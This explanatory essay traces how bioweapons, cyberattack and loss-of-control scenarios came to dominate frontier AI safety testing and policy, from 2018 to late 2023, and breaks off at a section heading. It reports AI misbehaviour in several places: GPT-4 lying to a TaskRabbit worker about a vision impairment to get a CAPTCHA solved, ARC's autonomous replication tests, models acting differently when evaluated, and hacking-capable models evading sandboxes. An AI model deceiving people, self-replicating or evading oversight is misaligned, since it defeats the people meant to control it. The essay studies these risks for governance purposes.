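# How a few threat scenarios came to dominate frontier AI safety

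## The scenarios, and the possible reasons for their dominance

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build the models, government institutes that test them and a few independent research groups do most of the work. When these organisations examine a new model, they mostly ask whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help someone break into computer systems, or act outside human control. AI could also do harm by putting people out of work, discriminating at scale or wearing down people's habit of thinking for themselves, but company safety policies seldom set tests for these harms.

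Each danger on the short list is a threat scenario, which specifies who acts, what the AI contributes and what damage follows.

### Three routes to harm

In the weapons scenario, a person wants to kill many people but lacks the training to do it. The model suggests a pathogen or toxin, explains how to get materials, guides the person through a laboratory procedure and works out why the last attempt failed. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the AI company consortium Frontier Model Forum, compared the policies of six members and found nearly the same threshold in each. A model crosses it by giving significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, compared with the other resources they could use.

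That comparison is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the best other resources, such as a search engine. Uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold, as the Forum quotes it, compares full access to the model with what was online in 2023, and assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as ordinary tools improve, but makes it less realistic over time. Even with a model's advice, an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, so the Forum treats its threshold more as a reason for further assessment and safeguards than as proof of danger.

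Companies usually file this scenario under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), a category they took from arms control and defence. Their work covers less than the label suggests. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it puts biological tests first because biological threats could be the most severe, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

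In the cyberattack scenario, an attacker, perhaps a criminal group or a state, uses a model to find a flaw in software, write code to exploit it and, in the most extreme version, run the whole break-in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders want the same skill, to find and repair flaws first. A test that detects the skill therefore doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

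Both of these are misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In a loss of control, by contrast, the AI system itself comes to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. One version is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and continues to run without human control. To do this, a model would have to move its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new machines, pass a cloud provider's identity checks, cover its costs and resist attempts to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They classify the scenario as a malfunction, the same category as invented facts and faulty code. In February 2026 they judged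 that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also reported that experts disagreed deeply about the future, with some calling the scenario implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as an outcome.

Misuse and malfunction can overlap, since a person could instruct a model to escape control. The dangers are also technically linked. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) points out that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. This is one reason loss of control usually appears alongside the two misuse scenarios. Another is that companies handle all three through the same procedures.

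### How a test result leads to a safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has a skill that could contribute to large-scale harm. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. A safety framework is the published policy in which a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Most of these policies cover some mix of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

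The tests vary widely in cost and in what they can establish. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three approaches. The cheapest compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. A more thorough one tests whether the model removes a bottleneck, a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to build a weapon. In the most demanding, people work through a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. Companies also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. This can reveal failures that a fixed set of questions would miss.

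In a hypothetical example, a company commits not to release a model without extra protection if it raises novices' success rate at a difficult laboratory task by 25 percentage points or more. The testers choose a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as making a weapon. They recruit 60 people with no laboratory training and give 30 of them internet access and the other 30 internet access plus the model with its safeguards removed. Six people in the internet group succeed (20%), compared with 15 in the model group (50%). The uplift is 30 points, so the model has crossed the threshold. The company delays the release, builds a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and hires red-teamers to try to break the filter before the model is released.

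Real results are rarely so clear. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Longer laboratory trials have not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are out by the time a trial ends. Companies have often acted without being sure of the risk. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models could help a novice build a weapon.

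The same happened with hacking in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule this out. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The choice of which dangers get a threshold therefore matters, because a danger without one cannot stop a release by this route, however large it is.

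### Dominant where, and neglected by what measure

The claim that these scenarios dominate AI safety can be about testing, spending or public debate. In testing, it means that they take up most of the evaluations that companies and institutes run. In spending, it means that they receive most of the money and staff, and in public debate, that they get most of the attention in hearings, newspapers and speeches.

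A scenario can dominate public debate without dominating testing or spending. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, complains that congressional hearings, op-eds and technology entrepreneurs have increasingly treated AI safety as a matter of human extinction by a superintelligent system, and that this one extreme scenario narrows the idea of what safety work should cover. If that is right, the scenario that dominates debate is an extreme form of loss of control, while a company's testers may spend most of their week on virology questions and hacking exercises. On spending, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers have limited resources and should address more urgent harms first. Evidence that a scenario dominates in one area is weak evidence that it dominates in another. For instance, a count of thresholds in company policies doesn't show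 how companies divide their budgets.

A danger is neglected, in the sense used here, if its share of attention is smaller than its share of expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people, and another kills 2,000 people every year. The expected tolls are 10,000 and 2,000 deaths a year. If both get the same attention, the first danger is neglected, because it accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm and gets half the attention. If its chance were instead 1 in 100,000, its expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, and the second danger would be badly neglected. Only the probability differs between the two cases, and nobody can measure it well, so people who agree on every fact about budgets and tests can still disagree about which dangers are neglected.

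The estimate of expected harm should assume that nobody works on the danger, because otherwise successful prevention would look like wasted effort. Attention also includes work done under other names. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because other bodies assess such concerns. Courts, regulators and university departments may still be working on a topic that an AI safety report has dropped.

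The calculation is hardest for structural risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI interacts with markets, institutions and politics rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. A slow loss of public trust or entry-level jobs has no specific date and no agreed unit of damage. Nobody has yet estimated the size of such risks well, which is a reason to be cautious about calling them neglected, though the lack of good estimates may itself be a symptom of neglect.

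### Six explanations

Six explanations for the dominance of these scenarios deserve testing. More than one can be true, and probably several are. A danger might be considered because it is severe, chosen because it is easy to test, and kept out of habit. The explanations differ in the evidence we would expect to find if each were true.

The simplest explanation is that these dangers really are the worst. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) found that companies almost universally put CBRN threats in their highest class of risk, but this shows only that companies agree, not that they are right about severity. Stronger evidence would be realistic trials finding large uplift, or a record of serious incidents. The explanation would be weaker if such trials found little uplift, if most of the recorded harm came from dangers that are not on the list, or if companies gave no reasons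 for what they leave out. At least one company gave none; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised its framework for excluding loss of control with no justification. OpenAI's criteria also show that severity alone does not determine which risks it tracks closely. A risk must be severe, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a harm that built up slowly and could be remedied would not qualify, however large it was.

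A second possible explanation is that funders and advocates made these scenarios dominant. On this account, philanthropists and campaigners who worried about catastrophe paid for the early research and trained the people who later staffed companies and institutes, and those people brought the same priorities with them. If so, grants should come before a topic's growth, former grantees should have helped write the lists of threats, and risks with equally strong evidence but no patron should have been left off. The explanation is weaker if the topics were already growing before they were funded, or if organisations with no ties to the funders reached the same list independently. Timing alone cannot settle the question, because grants would come before growth whether funders had correctly spotted a grave danger early or persuaded everyone to worry about a false one.

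Ease of testing is the explanation that companies come closest to giving themselves. It attributes a risk's dominance to legibility, meaning how easily an institution can define, measure and act on the risk with the tools it has. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". If the explanation is right, dangers will join the list when good tests appear and drop off when tests disappoint, even if nobody changes their mind about how bad the dangers are. Persuasion is a natural test case, since OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework but not in the 2025 version. Dangers that companies keep on the list despite testing them poorly count against the explanation. Loss of control may be one, because some models can now tell when they are being evaluated and behave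 differently. Causation could also run the other way, since tests mature where people have already put in years of work.

The role of security agencies is another possible explanation. Governments already had laws, laboratories and specialist staff for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so they could handle AI dangers of those kinds within existing structures. Staff lists that lean towards defence, intelligence and biosecurity would support this explanation, as would official documents that reuse old categories unchanged. One small sign of such reuse is that "radiological and nuclear" remains in a label that mostly covers biology. The explanation is much weaker for loss of control, which did not clearly belong in any existing security department. And if researchers and companies had settled the list before any agency took an interest, the agencies could have reinforced it without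 having caused it.

Companies may also gain from the list. A warning that a product could help destroy a city also implies that the product is powerful. Talk of future catastrophe may draw attention away from present complaints about copyright or discrimination, over which companies face legal bills, and expensive testing rules may weigh most on smaller rivals. Internal documents or lobbying records would be the best evidence of such motives. Without those, one can look at what companies are willing to spend. Self-interest becomes a more plausible part of the explanation if they act on listed dangers only where action is cheap, and less plausible if they give up substantial revenue over one. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic wrote that it could put its current biological and chemical protections in place at reasonable cost, but that it might be unable to meet the demands of higher levels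 alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company's 2026 policy keeps those protections as a firm commitment but recasts some earlier promises as recommendations to the whole industry. This fits self-interest, but it fits equally well with the company's own explanation that one developer cannot bear such costs while its competitors do not.

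The last explanation is path dependence, in which early choices persist because later work, rules and careers are built on them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Laws and official codes followed, and the European Union's code of practice now names cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Path dependence predicts that latecomers will borrow wording and that the list will barely change when evidence about the dangers does. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of its policy by May 2026, but the threshold changes it describes mostly redraw lines within chemical and biological weapons and within AI research. Path dependence would predict such adjustments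 inside fixed categories. A category that entered or left many companies' lists soon after new findings about its danger would be stronger evidence against path dependence than these revisions. At most, path dependence explains why the list lasted, and the other five explanations must account for why these dangers were on it in the first place.

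## How the list of dangers was first drawn up, to mid-2023

The fear that a small group could make a biological weapon is decades older than the language models that companies now test for that risk. In 2018, AI researchers described ways people might misuse their technology, but did not include a biological attack. Five years later, the head of an AI company warned the US Senate about that danger. The list of dangers changed several times in between, and often the same people changed it.

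### Bioterrorism before language models

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and had also tried repeatedly to spread biological agents, apparently without killing anyone. Six years later someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades and who died before he could be tried.

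Neither case involved a novice. Aum had scientists but still failed with biological weapons, while Ivins, if the FBI was right, succeeded after a career spent working with one organism. This suggests that practical experience with the agent mattered more than money or general education, although two cases are very few to generalise from.

Emergency planners started instead by assuming that an attack had happened. In June 2001, a few months before the anthrax letters, a Johns Hopkins University centre and its partners ran Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials played the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. The imagined disease reached 25 states within two weeks. The organisers wanted to test the government's response, so they assumed the attackers had obtained the virus and released it successfully. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the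 exercise gave no information about how likely such an attack was. In the decade after the letters, the US government spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence. By the time AI companies wanted advice about biological weapons, biodefence was an established profession they could consult.

That profession disagreed about what stops people from making such weapons. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American intelligence analysts paid too much attention to materials and published methods and neglected tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people pick up by working beside someone who already has it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drew on interviews with former weapons scientists to explain why even well-funded state programmes often fell short. Skills disappeared when teams broke up, and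 secrecy kept departments from learning from each other. Other specialists replied that biotechnology was steadily removing the need for such skill, because companies had begun to sell kits and services for work that once took years of training.

Language models complicate this dispute. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions about a failed procedure, which a textbook can't, but it can't do the lab work. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay on the sources behind one policy paper's claims about AI and bioterrorism, proposes two conditions for taking the danger seriously. The model must provide uplift, meaning help beyond what people could get without it, and a lack of information must be what stops people from carrying out attacks. The essay quotes one hypothesis about Aum, that its chief biologist didn't understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot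 could have corrected that error, but a textbook could have too, so the example meets the second condition at most.

### Three kinds of attack, none of them biological

In February 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which both studied threats to humanity's survival, held a workshop on how people might misuse AI. According to the Cambridge centre, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. Of the 36 people listed as participants, eleven belonged to the two institutes and one came from an organisation that works on biological risk.

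A year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the attacks they expected into digital, physical and political ones. The digital attacks included phishing messages that an AI system tailors to each victim, and automated searches for flaws in software. As an example of a physical attack, they described an assassin who hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make that a ministry uses. The robot cleans alongside the ministry's own machines until it recognises the finance minister, then explodes. The political attacks included fake videos, targeted propaganda and surveillance by governments. In one scenario, the police arrest a man because software has flagged his angry posts and his online shopping.

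Biology appears in the report mainly as a field with useful experience in handling dangerous research. Brundage and colleagues pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, where scientists promoted a moratorium on certain experiments. The report has no scenario for a biological attack, although people who worked on the risk of human extinction organised the workshop and the two institutes also had researchers working on engineered pandemics. This omission counts against a simple version of the theory that advocates put bioterrorism on the list. A likely reason for it is that the report covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023, one month before GPT-4 was released.

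*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also excluded several kinds of harm. It left accidents to a separate literature on AI safety. It also set aside indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, and threats that arise when nobody means any harm, such as companies cutting corners on safety to beat their competitors. It called these threats "real, important, and urgent", but outside its scope. The reason it gave for concentrating on deliberate misuse was that researchers had so far paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias.

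Most of the evidence came from demonstrations. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, though they noted that such attacks would be hard to recognise. They relied on work by security researchers, including a system that wrote personalised Twitter messages and persuaded many people to click on a link. They also expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hacking, which would have been an argument for putting persuasion near the top of any later list.

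Two of their suggestions had more lasting influence than their warnings about robots. They recommended that AI developers make extensive use of red-teaming, a practice taken from computer security and the military, and they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their results. OpenAI tried the second idea within a year.

### GPT-2 and the fear of disinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019. The company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said it would withhold the full model because of possible malicious uses and publish a much smaller one instead. OpenAI's main worry was disinformation, along with spam, fake news and people impersonating others by email.

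Many specialists thought OpenAI was overreacting by withholding GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response from academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only for publicity. The suspicion that companies benefit from talking about danger therefore dates back to the first decision to withhold a model.

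In May the company switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time, MIT Technology Review reported. The first version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training) and the last, in November, had about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in the nine months to November. The team watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, Cornell University studied how easily its text fooled people, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written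 text.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse in public forums, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The team believed that media attention after the first announcement had prompted these discussions, so the warning itself may have caused some of the interest they then monitored. They cautioned that skilled groups, especially those working for governments, would not plan a campaign on an open forum, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Finding no direct misuse of a fairly weak model over nine months is also little evidence about how people would use stronger ones.

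The 2018 list had already shrunk by the time of the GPT-2 report. Exploding robots and swarms of drones dropped out because GPT-2 could only write text. Government surveillance, which had been a large part of the political category, dropped out too. The people involved changed less than the list did. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on both reports, and their colleague Amanda Askell had attended the 2017 workshop. From then on, the list tended to follow whatever the newest product could do, which is sensible for a company deciding whether to release it but less useful as a survey of what AI might do to society.

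### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

Chemical weapons entered the discussion through a different kind of AI. In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about misuse at a conference. The company's researchers normally used a generative model that proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. To prepare the talk, they reversed the scoring so that the model rewarded toxicity. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that in under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic.

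The number was memorable, and people often cited it without the qualifications. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational methods in cancer research, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine, but not whether its new molecules were poisonous. An attacker would still have to make and deliver the substance, and someone able to do that could already use chemical agents known to work. It is therefore hard to say how much the model would have helped.

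The experiment also provides little evidence about chatbots. It required chemists, a specialised model and a set of toxicity data, whereas the scenario that companies later adopted involves an untrained person who asks a general-purpose model for help. Both can lead to a chemical attack, but they require different safeguards. A filter on a chatbot's answers has no effect on a drug-design program running on a laboratory's own computer. Urbina and colleagues did bring in weapons expertise that earlier AI documents had lacked. A government weapons-protection laboratory had started the work, and two of the four authors were specialists in weapons of this kind.

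### Twelve risk areas for GPT-4

Companies began testing language models for weapons and loss-of-control risks before release with GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which described the model's risks and the work to reduce them, covered twelve areas, a far broader range than the short list companies use now.

| Risk area | What OpenAI or its testers did or found |
|---|---|
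| Hallucinations (invented facts) | GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points better than its predecessor at avoiding them in open-ended questions |
| Harmful content | An early version gave self-harm advice and wrote hate speech; the released version refused more often |
| Bias and unequal quality of service | The model reinforced stereotypes and worked less well in some languages |
| Disinformation | It could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
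| Weapons | It shortened research, but many answers were vague or wrong |
| Privacy | Combined with outside data, it could help someone identify private individuals |
| Cybersecurity | It explained some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them |
| Risky emergent behaviours | It failed an early test of autonomous replication |
| Interactions with other systems | With chemistry tools attached, it found a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug |
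| Economic impacts | OpenAI expected effects on jobs, including legal work, and planned surveys and experiments |
| Acceleration (AI companies racing each other) | Forecasters predicted that a later, quieter launch would reduce it |
| Overreliance | The model's cautious tone might lead people to trust it too much |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including fairness, chemistry, nuclear risk, economics, education and healthcare. The company started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had people test those, and adjusted as it went. Its reasons for choosing the fields included problems already observed in AI systems and growing user interest in some subjects, neither of which measures how much harm a danger could do.

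The company had picked people for their previous research or experience in the chosen areas, and most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It admitted that this approach probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This is very direct evidence of path dependence, since an expert on nuclear proliferation is unlikely to report that the company should have been looking at something else. Still, the resulting list included jobs, bias and privacy, so the narrowing to three or four dangers must have happened later.

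The weapons testing covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, the four CBRN types, and OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*, suggested that no Silicon Valley product announcement had cited that definition before. This supports the idea that the list inherited its categories from defence, though there is no sign that a security agency asked for them. Experts who already thought in these terms could have brought the vocabulary with them.

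Testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that the model cut research time, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. They judged that it would help people without scientific training most. The comparison was a precursor to later uplift studies, but it measured only how fast someone could find information. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon, and OpenAI acknowledged that information is only part of what an attacker needs. The model's longer answers were more likely to contain errors, which could set an attacker back.

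Some of the experts were not very worried. Lauren Kahn, who studied accidental conflict between states at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version without safety training, and told Gaulkin that it was not "that scary". Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks said GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring materials and having a usable weapon. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, doubted that research was the main obstacle for attackers. He thought the greater danger at the time was a state using AI to design harmful compounds directly, which is closer to what Urbina and colleagues had done than to a chatbot helping a novice.

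To test whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, OpenAI gave early versions of it to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself, and investigated how far this system could get with a small amount of money and access to a cloud computer. ARC tested parts of the task separately, such as installing another language model on a new server or carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person.

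In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. The model did deceive the worker, but while carrying out a task that people had set it. Overall, ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, but this finding was provisional because ARC could not train the model further for the task and never tested the version that OpenAI released.

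OpenAI's testing is evidence against the idea that dangers came to be seen as major because they were easy to test. The company had automated, quantitative tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on illegal acts. For weapons, it relied on experts who typed in questions and judged the answers, and for replication it had a rough first experiment by ARC, an outside group. If the quality of the available tests had determined what counted as a major risk in March 2023, everyday harmful content would have ranked first. OpenAI said it looked for power-seeking, the broader behaviour that ARC's test was meant to probe, because the possible harm was severe.

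### Nine capabilities, and what fell outside them

Two months later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and during training. They listed nine:

- cyber-offence, meaning finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
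- political strategy, or the planning needed to gain and use political influence
- weapons acquisition, which includes help with building new weapons
- planning over long periods
- AI development, including making other researchers more productive
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether a test is under way
- self-proliferation, their term for what ARC had tested

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined an extreme risk as one that could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption to the social and political order. It noted that researchers already had many tests for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but very few for harm on this scale. Like the 2018 report, the paper was meant to fill a gap.

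Only four of the twelve areas in OpenAI's document have a clear counterpart among the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues: disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity and risky emergent behaviours. Shevlane and colleagues left out bias, harmful content and mistakes by incompetent models, which include most of what OpenAI had called hallucinations, because tests for these existed elsewhere. They also left out structural risks, explaining that these depend so heavily on factors outside the model that testing it "sheds less light" on them. Measuring whether a model writes a persuasive lie, for example, doesn't show what happens to newspapers or elections when millions of people use the model.

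This is the clearest early case of a method determining which dangers were listed. The authors knew about structural risk, and Allan Dafoe, the last author, had co-written the 2019 essay they cited for the idea. They called the omitted risks important and listed factors beyond the model first among the limitations of testing. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a summary for a wider audience, repeated that some risks could be missed because they depend on social, political and economic forces. Leaving these risks out was logical in a paper about testing models, but a list designed for one method becomes misleading if a company uses it as a full account of severe risk.

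Other methods existed. To study the danger of a race between AI companies, OpenAI had asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's launch would affect its competitors. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce the pressure to race, and that quieter publicity would too. OpenAI called this approach experimental, and forecasts are weaker evidence than a direct measurement. But they let the company examine a structural risk before a release and gave it some practical ways to reduce that risk.

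Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for the companies that would run the tests: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others came from universities, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and ARC. None listed a government agency as an affiliation. Five of the 21, including Clark, Dafoe and Shahar Avin, had also co-written the 2018 report. The authors thanked the participants in a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, which Jade Leung of OpenAI and two others had organised.

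Several of the capabilities matched work that these organisations had already begun. ARC was testing self-proliferation, OpenAI had tested hacking and the purchase of chemicals, and DeepMind had a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word. But the list also included political strategy and situational awareness, for which the paper described no finished test. The paper said it would be harder still to establish that a model was safely aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Earlier work seems to have helped some dangers onto the list without determining all of it.

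Shevlane and colleagues also offered a rule of thumb that suited companies' needs. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is badly aligned. This assumption spares testers from estimating how likely misuse is. But it also means that a way of causing disaster that almost nobody would try is rated as dangerous as one that many people would try, so developers can't use the rule to decide which danger deserves the most attention.

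### Biology reaches the Senate

On 25 July 2023, four days after seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. While at OpenAI, he had attended the 2017 workshop and co-written the report that included no biological attacks. His testimony gave biology a central place. He divided AI risks into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as large-scale biological attacks, and long-term ones such as systems that escape human control, and he asked senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks.

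*Propaganda or Science* quotes Amodei's argument that some stages of misusing biology require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that existing AI systems could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same rate, he argued, there was a substantial risk that systems would supply all of it in two to three years, unless companies added safeguards. His argument bears on an older dispute among biosecurity specialists. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that published information was not enough, and Amodei agreed, but suggested that a model might provide the rest. Evidence was most needed on whether a model's advice can replace practice in a laboratory.

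The evidence came from Anthropic's own red-teaming. In a blog post that month, the company reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of its models. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with internet access alone, and that the effect was probably small at the time but growing.

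*Propaganda or Science* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could check this. The company published no data and did not say what "small" meant, or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet for the same answers. Without that comparison, the red-teaming can show that a model can give dangerous information but not that it provides uplift. The other experiment that policy papers cited that year, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had no control group either.

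Some of the secrecy was reasonable. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in May that publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests, or the questions used in them, could help attackers. But Anthropic could have described its comparison with internet searches without revealing any answers. Instead, senators had to rely on the judgement of a company that was selling the technology, which is a poor basis for policy even if the judgement was right. The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were AI researchers, and Bengio had co-written the May paper. No biosecurity specialist testified. Amodei did give a date for his prediction, between July 2025 and July 2026, and by then experiments with real novices could begin to test it.

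## How the list entered company policies, government institutes and law

On 21 July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their new models for danger. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which sets out the promises, lists five subjects that deserve "significant attention" in red-teaming:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a model can "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons
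- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

All five match areas in which OpenAI had tested GPT-4 earlier that year, so officials probably drew on work that companies were already doing. The promises were voluntary and covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Companies agreed to test for bias, report how their models affected fairness, and prioritize research on discrimination and privacy.

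### What the government could demand

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model" for the models the government wanted to watch. The order defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). It gives three examples of such tasks, which are the same ones on the short list that companies use now: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations", and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight".

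The order also required developers of these models to report their test results. Until federal guidance on testing was ready, they had to report on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are four of the five July subjects, in the same order, with bias left out.

The most likely reason is legal. Biden's power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a law for securing what the national defence needs, and discriminatory answers from a chatbot would have been hard to fit under it. Officials still cared about bias. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination in housing, hiring and the courts, and even its definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But the tests that companies had to report were now a matter of national security, and bias was left to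 civil rights policy.

The order's reporting rule was stricter for biology. It covered general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At the time, nobody had published a controlled trial of whether a chatbot helps novices make weapons. The order also told the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to build tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, "using existing solutions where possible". This is what one would expect if security agencies shaped the list, since the department already knew how to handle those dangers.

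### Two summits

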